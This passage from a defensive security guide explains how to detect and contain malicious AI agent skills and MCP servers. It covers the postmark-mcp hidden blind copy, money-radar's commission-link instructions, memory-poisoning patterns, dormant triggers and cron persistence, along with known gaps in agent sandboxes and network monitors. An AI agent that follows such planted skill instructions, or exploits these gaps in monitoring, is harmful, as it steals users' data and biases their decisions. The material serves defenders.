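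In the case of postmark-mcp, which Koi reported in September 2025, even the account was correct. Postmark-mcp was an MCP server, a program that gives an AI assistant extra tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Its developer had copied a legitimate tool for sending email through Postmark, a commercial mail service. Koi says that fifteen versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages, confirms the version and the method.

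Koi's estimate of the damage is less certain. Koi assumed that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in use, or about 300 organisations, and that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. That gives 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. But The Hacker News (2025) reports only 1,643 downloads in total, and that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September, eleven days before OSV published its entry. This doesn't fit Koi's description of a tool that businesses had relied on for months.

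The tool sent each email to Postmark, as its users expected, and Postmark delivered the stolen copy, so the user's computer didn't have to contact the developer's domain. A traffic monitor would have recorded the expected destination. The extra recipient address added only a few dozen bytes to each message, too few to stand out by volume.

Koi recommends searching email logs for blind copies to the developer's domain, as does Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025). That works once someone has identified the domain. To find copies sent to an unknown attacker, the defender can compare the recipients in the mail service's log with those the user requested. The details to check differ between services.

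| Detail | What it can expose | Where to find it | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | A skill that uses a stranger's bot or API key | Decrypted requests | The skill uses the user's own account |
| Path | An upload to a stranger's project on a shared site | Decrypted requests | The service puts the project's name in the request body |
| Data volume | The theft of many files | Flow log | The stolen item is a key or password |
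| Recipient | An extra copy of an email | The mail service's log | The service doesn't record recipients |

### Harm without a new connection

A skill can change files on the user's machine without using the network. The files most worth protecting hold the agent's instructions and memory, because a change there can affect later tasks unrelated to the skill. Firmis Labs, a security vendor that scanned the files of 40,059 skills, reports that 637 of them (1.6 per cent) contained patterns for planting instructions in other agents' memory or prompts. These matches are not confirmed attacks, and Firmis Labs found that security tools set off its rules unusually often. The best safeguard is to hash the agent's settings and memory files before and after the skill runs, and to examine any change that the task doesn't explain.

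A skill can bias an agent's advice without changing any files. The list that money-radar fetched had about 60 products in eight categories, and each product had a link that could earn the publisher a commission. The instructions told the agent to always use those links. The publisher could change the list at any time, so a user asking which brokerage to use might get a different answer a week later because the commissions had changed. The traffic was an ordinary download from a documented address, and the skill didn't need to steal any data.

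To find this kind of harm, someone has to read the agent's answers. Comparing the agent's recommendations with those from a control run without the skill can help. People install such a skill for its product data, so some difference is normal, and a person has to judge whether the recommendations serve the user or the publisher. Saving each version of the list would at least show what the publisher changed and when.

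A skill can also misuse accounts that the agent is already signed in to. Suppose a skill tells an agent to make a private folder public on a company's document service. The agent contacts a service it uses routinely, perhaps over a connection that was already open. If the service is in the baseline, the comparison excludes the connection. If the user had asked the agent to edit a document there, an investigator would probably attribute the connection to that request.

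The document service's audit log would show the change to the folder's settings. Organisations can limit the damage beforehand by giving the agent an account with few permissions and requiring a person to approve payments and changes to sharing. ClawHub's security review of letssendit gave similar advice, suggesting a separate wallet with little money in it or a person to sign each transaction. ClawHub found nothing wrong with the skill's network destinations, but rated it suspicious partly because its documentation didn't explain how the agent should handle the wallet's private keys.

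### Behaviour that nothing has triggered yet

A monitor can't record a connection that hasn't happened. The harmful code may already be in the skill but set to run only on a certain date or for a certain type of request, as in report-brief-sync, whose helper program would steal login details only under certain conditions. The author may also not have added the harmful code yet. A test of postmark-mcp before version 1.0.16 would correctly have found nothing wrong. The skills in the Zenity campaign also began as harmless copies.

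Repeated tests help only if each run has some chance of triggering the behaviour. If a skill contacts a hidden server in 1 per cent of uses, at random, five test runs have only about a 5 per cent chance of recording the connection, and the defender would need 299 runs to reach 95 per cent. If the skill waits for a date next spring, or for a decision by the attacker, no number of runs before then would reveal the behaviour.

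The best response is to keep monitoring the skill's traffic for as long as it is installed and to repeat the sandbox tests after each update. The separate list of addresses in the skill's code can give an earlier warning.

Monitoring may have to continue after the user removes the skill. Unit 42 describes early ClawHub skills, presented as automatic updaters, that set up a scheduled job on the user's machine. The job kept contacting the attackers' server after the skill was gone. Before closing the case, the defender should look for scheduled jobs and background programs that the skill created.

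### An author who documents the hostile endpoint

To get a hostile server past the comparison, a skill's author only has to mention it in the documentation along with a plausible reason.

ClawHub's *MoneyRadar* (2026) shows that disclosure can count in a skill's favour. In this audit, dated 1 May, ClawHub passed the money-radar skill and described its contact with laosji.net as "disclosed and central to the skill's purpose", though it warned users about the tracked referral links. Unit 42 reported that the same domain had already appeared in paste-jacking campaigns, in which a web page secretly changes the text that a user copies from it. Both descriptions can be true, because a skill can disclose that it contacts an untrustworthy server.

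The best reply is to stop accepting every entry in D automatically. For each documented endpoint, a reviewer finds out who owns the domain, whether it has a record of abuse and why the skill needs it. If V is the set of entries that pass this review, the comparison becomes:

discrepancies = O \ (V ∪ B)

Under this rule, money-radar's connection to laosji.net would count as a discrepancy if the reviewer had found the domain's history. The AIR skill would fail the review too, because Google doesn't own stitch-design.ai. The extra work is manageable for a skill that lists one or two servers, but not for a web-research skill.

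Even the original comparison makes attacks a little harder. Attackers must either leave a server out of the documentation and risk a discrepancy, or publish its address where anyone can look it up before installing the skill. Once researchers have identified a hostile server, they can also quickly search a whole marketplace for other skills that name it in SKILL.md.

Reviewing the endpoints would help less with letssendit. A reviewer could confirm that letssendit.fun belonged to the people behind the skill and that the skill needed it to organise token launches, but would not learn that the operator planned to buy tokens before the agents received theirs. ClawHub advised users to do their own checks of the escrow arrangements and the contracts holding the money, which they could not do from a log of connections.

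## Investigating a discrepancy and blocking connections

Datadog Security Labs ends its study of malicious skills with four questions to answer after an incident: what executed, what it accessed, where it connected, and which credentials may need replacing. A discrepancy between a skill's traffic and its documentation shows only where the skill connected. An analyst has to answer the other three questions from records that may be lost if someone deletes the skill too soon.

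### From an alert to a decision

Take the earlier example of invoice-helper, whose script opened the user's cloud credentials file and then sent 2 kilobytes to telemetry-sync.example.

The analyst first preserves the records by copying the skill's folder and computing its hash, exporting the process, DNS and connection logs, and saving the agent's conversation and a list of running programs and scheduled jobs. The machine should come off the network but stay switched on, because a malicious program may exist only in memory. If the records already show that a process read credentials before connecting, someone else should revoke those credentials from another machine while the analyst works. Revoking them destroys no evidence on the first machine, and anyone who stole them can use them until they are revoked.

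Next the analyst confirms that the skill made the connection, though there is little doubt of that here. If something else made it, the connection could still be harmful, so the investigation continues.

The analyst then reads the installed version, which may differ from the one now on the marketplace. If its hash differs from the approved copy's, the changes between the two are the best place to start. The analyst looks for the code or instruction that caused the connection to the server and works out what was sent. An agent with access to tools shouldn't read the skill for the analyst, since it might follow the skill's instructions.

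To find out what data was within reach, the analyst needs to distinguish what the process could read from what it opened and what it sent. Connection logs seldom show what it sent, but the byte count gives a rough upper limit on the amount. Two kilobytes could hold a credentials file but not a year of invoices. If the sensor doesn't log file access either, the analyst has to assume that the process opened everything it could read, which is usually a lot. According to Anthropic, even commands inside Claude Code's sandbox can by default read most of the computer, including credential files.

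| Decision | When it fits | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation fix | The analyst knows who owns the server and why the skill needs it, and nothing sensitive left | The author adds the endpoint, and a reviewer approves the new text |
| Block | The connection has no good explanation, but the process had nothing sensitive within reach | The organisation blocks the server and disables the skill |
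| Incident | The process read credentials or private data before connecting, or ran an unknown program | The organisation isolates the machine, revokes credentials and searches other machines for the same server |

invoice-helper's connection to telemetry-sync.example is an incident, even if the author later offers an innocent explanation. Its connection to the package registry probably needs only a documentation fix.

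In Claude Code, an administrator can disable a single skill by naming it in a deny rule or by setting it to "off" in `skillOverrides`, though the second method doesn't work for skills from plugins. Either method prevents future use of the skill but doesn't stop a program the skill has already started.

### Why the alert may come after the loss

The load-time version of Datadog's Clawsights test uploaded the GitHub token in a single web request. Even if a monitor had raised an alert as soon as it logged the connection, an analyst could not have stopped the upload in time, because the request takes a fraction of a second.

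The alert shortens the time the thief can use the token. If the theft happened at 14:03 and someone revoked the token at 15:00, the thief had 57 minutes. Without an alert, the token might have worked until it expired. How much the thief could do in that time depends on what the token gives access to. Datadog Security Labs notes that it might open private code repositories and package registries.

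Detection is more useful against attacks that take longer. The ClawHavoc scripts fetched a second script and then a program before they stole anything, so blocking connections soon after the first undocumented one might have prevented the theft. Cutting the connection also ends an attacker's remote control of a machine.

### Blocking by default

A default-deny allowlist blocks every connection to a server that isn't on it. With only api.ledger.example on the list, invoice-helper's script could not have reached telemetry-sync.example, and the credentials would have stayed on the machine. The blocked attempt is still a discrepancy and needs the same investigation, but far less urgently.

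The same allowlist would have broken invoice-helper, because the agent could not have downloaded the missing library from the package registry. With alerts alone, an analyst spends some time checking a harmless new server, usually after the work is finished, whereas an allowlist stops the work until somebody approves the server. People who are interrupted often enough tend to approve whatever appears, or ask for entries so broad that the list hardly restricts anything.

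An allowlist built from documentation also permits any server a malicious author has documented. Such a list would have included money-radar's server. An attacker can also send stolen data through a permitted service. Allowlists suit skills with one or two fixed servers much better than skills that do web research.

An administrator can also keep the credential away from the skill by masking it in Claude Code's sandbox. Commands then receive a placeholder, and a proxy inserts the real value only in requests to chosen servers. A skill that sent the placeholder to telemetry-sync.example would not have disclosed the real credential. Masking requires an experimental setting that decrypts traffic at the proxy. On macOS, Claude Code blocks credential files instead of masking them. The administrator should name the servers for each credential, because otherwise the proxy inserts the real value in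 requests to every server on the allowlist.

### Claude Code's sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox restricts the shell commands the agent runs and any programs those commands start. On Linux, a sandboxed command can reach the network only through a proxy on the user's machine, which checks the name of each requested server. macOS uses a different mechanism with much the same effect. The sandbox is off by default. Once it is on, the list of allowed domains starts empty, and in the ordinary interactive mode Claude Code asks the user about each new server.

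Several settings turn these prompts into a firm policy.

| Setting | Effect | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| `strictAllowlist` | Refuses unlisted servers without asking | Users can add servers to their own lists |
| `allowManagedDomainsOnly` | Accepts only the administrator's list | Tools outside the sandbox can reach other servers |
| `failIfUnavailable` | Stops Claude Code from starting if the sandbox can't | Users can still run other programs without a sandbox |
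| `allowUnsandboxedCommands`, set to false | Prevents the agent from retrying a blocked command outside the sandbox | Commands on a separate list of exceptions still run outside it |
| `disableSkillShellExecution` | Replaces a skill's load-time commands with a notice | The agent can run a command that it reads in the skill |

The third setting is easy to overlook. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default, so a missing software package can leave a machine unprotected.

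`disableSkillShellExecution` blocks the shell commands that skills run at load time, but it isn't a network control, and it exempts bundled skills and those that an administrator deploys. Harmless skills, such as Anthropic's pull-request example, also lose the live data that their load-time commands fetch. A related setting, `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, makes Claude Code ignore tool approvals in personal and project skills. Datadog's test skill included an approval for every shell command.

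Hooks, including those that a skill registers, run outside the sandbox, as do local MCP servers and the agent's own page-fetching tool. An administrator can restrict hooks to those from plugins, which stops hooks in personal and project skills. To cover everything, Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox program, and setting network limits there.

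The proxy also relies on the server name that a program gives it and doesn't normally inspect the contents of encrypted traffic. Anthropic warns that a program may be able to use this to reach unlisted servers, and that allowing broad domains such as github.com can let data out. An organisation can substitute its own decrypting proxy, but that proxy must do all the filtering, because Claude Code's domain lists don't apply to traffic sent through it.

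Some legitimate tools don't work in the sandbox. Most database drivers ignore the proxy settings, so they can't connect even to a server on the allowlist. The usual remedy is to exempt the command from the sandbox, which gives it the user's full access to files and the network. Developers can add these exemptions in their own settings, and Anthropic provides no setting that lets administrators prevent this.

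### Codex and rules for individual skills

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, starts with stricter settings. In its default mode for work on a user's own machine, it has no network access unless the user enables it. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands then have unrestricted access unless the user also turns on a proxy that applies domain rules. An exact name in those rules matches only itself, while an entry such as `*.ledger.example` covers subdomains.

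OpenAI's *Permissions* describes how Codex groups its restrictions into named profiles. According to *Codex Permission Profiles*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum about the beta version, a profile can include network access by domain, and administrators can set lists that block everything not explicitly allowed. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the company's policy for its own staff, which allows expected destinations, blocks some others, requires approval for unfamiliar ones and limits web search to cached pages. This is a sensible compromise for a company whose developers can judge an unfamiliar domain, but it is weaker where users approve every prompt.

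None of these network rules is specific to an individual skill. Claude Code's lists apply to all sandboxed commands in a session. The narrowest rule is in its auto mode, where the agent can request access to the servers that one command needs and a second model reviews the request. The permission applies to that command until it ends, not to the skill that prompted it. In Codex, a user could create a profile for each skill and select it by hand, but this works only while the agent uses one skill at a time.

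Rules for individual programs in Windows' own firewall don't solve this either, because every Python skill runs as python.exe. A defender who wants rules for each skill today can run each one in its own container, with an allowlist copied from the skill's reviewed endpoints. This takes more work to set up, but invoice-helper could then reach its ledger server without every other skill gaining access too.

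### Traffic that continues after removal

The scheduled jobs in Unit 42's report outlasted the auto-updater skills that created them because cron, the scheduler on Linux and macOS, keeps its own list of commands and times. Deleting a skill's folder doesn't change that list or remove a program stored elsewhere. Underhill (2026), in *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw's ClawHub*, notes that many people run OpenClaw on always-on machines such as Mac minis. On such a machine, a job set for 3 a.m. will run every night, probably while nobody is watching.

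A skill can also stay active or return after its folder is deleted for less malicious reasons. In Claude Code, the skill's text and hooks stay active until the user closes the session. If the skill came from a claude.ai account, Claude Code downloads it again at the next sync unless the user also disables it there.

Clean-up therefore has to cover scheduled jobs, startup programs, shell startup files, the agent's settings and memory, and any other skills that appeared after the first one ran. The process log shows which of these the skill's programs created. If an unknown program ran with the user's full access, erasing the machine and reinstalling from a clean source is safer, because an analyst could easily miss a change. The organisation should keep the server blocked and watch for further attempts to reach it, since any new attempt from the cleaned machine means that something remains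 on it.

Erasing the machine doesn't stop a thief from using stolen credentials elsewhere. That traffic never crosses the victim's network, so the traffic check can't detect it. After an infection like ClawHavoc's, the owner has to replace every password and key that the malware could read, including the secrets that the agent was authorised to use. The steps for replacing them depend on the type of credential.

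| Credential | How to end the thief's access | Easily missed |
|---|---|---|
| API key or access token | Revoke it at the service, then issue a new one | The thief may have used it to create further keys |
| Password | Change it at the service | Existing logins may stay valid until the owner ends them |
| Key to a remote server | Remove the matching public key from every server | Old servers that nobody has used for months |
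| Cryptocurrency wallet key | Move the money to a new wallet | Nobody can revoke the old key |

The owner should revoke and replace the stolen credentials from a clean machine, because malware on the compromised one could steal the new credentials too. The owner should start with credentials that can create others, such as a cloud administrator's key or the password to an email account. The owner can then check the services' audit logs to see whether anyone used the old credentials between their theft and revocation.

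### A minimum for a small team

A team of five developers with no security staff will struggle to read alerts every day, so it should rely mainly on blocking, which works when nobody is watching. The team runs the agent in a container or virtual machine with only the credentials for the current project, preferably tokens that expire within days. It also turns on the strict allowlist and disables load-time commands. Before installing a new skill, someone reads it, saves a copy and records the connections it makes during one trial run.

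For web research, the team can use a second container with open network access and no credentials or private files beyond what the agent needs to reach its model. A skill there could still give bad advice, but it would have little to steal.

The team also needs a page that lists the credentials on each machine and where to revoke them. Writing it takes an hour or two and saves far more time during an incident. The rest probably takes a day or two to set up, an hour for each new skill and a few minutes whenever a task needs to connect to a new server. Claude Code includes the sandbox, but running it on Windows requires Microsoft's Linux environment or a container.

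### A minimum for a large organisation

A large organisation can enforce these limits centrally. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* explains that an administrator's settings override those of users and projects, except in a few cases where a stricter local value still applies. The organisation should offer reviewed skills through an internal catalogue and block the rest. Reviewers should check load-time commands especially carefully, because `disableSkillShellExecution` doesn't apply to skills that an administrator deploys.

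To run the traffic check, the organisation also needs process and connection logs from every machine that runs an agent, a saved D for each approved skill, and an analyst who can isolate a machine and revoke credentials at any hour. Underhill recommends rehearsing the response to an agent compromise, including revocation, isolation and the forensic review. A rehearsal can reveal, before a real compromise, that nobody knows who can revoke a particular key.

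Maintaining the allowlist may take much longer than investigating alerts. At the earlier illustrative rate of one false alarm a week across 100 skills, and half an hour for each, an organisation would spend about 26 hours a year on investigations. If 2,000 developers each requested one new server every three months, and each review took ten minutes, the reviews would take about 1,330 hours a year, or most of one person's working time. Grouping duplicate requests and approving common package registries in advance would reduce this considerably, but each approved registry is another place from which an agent can download malicious code.
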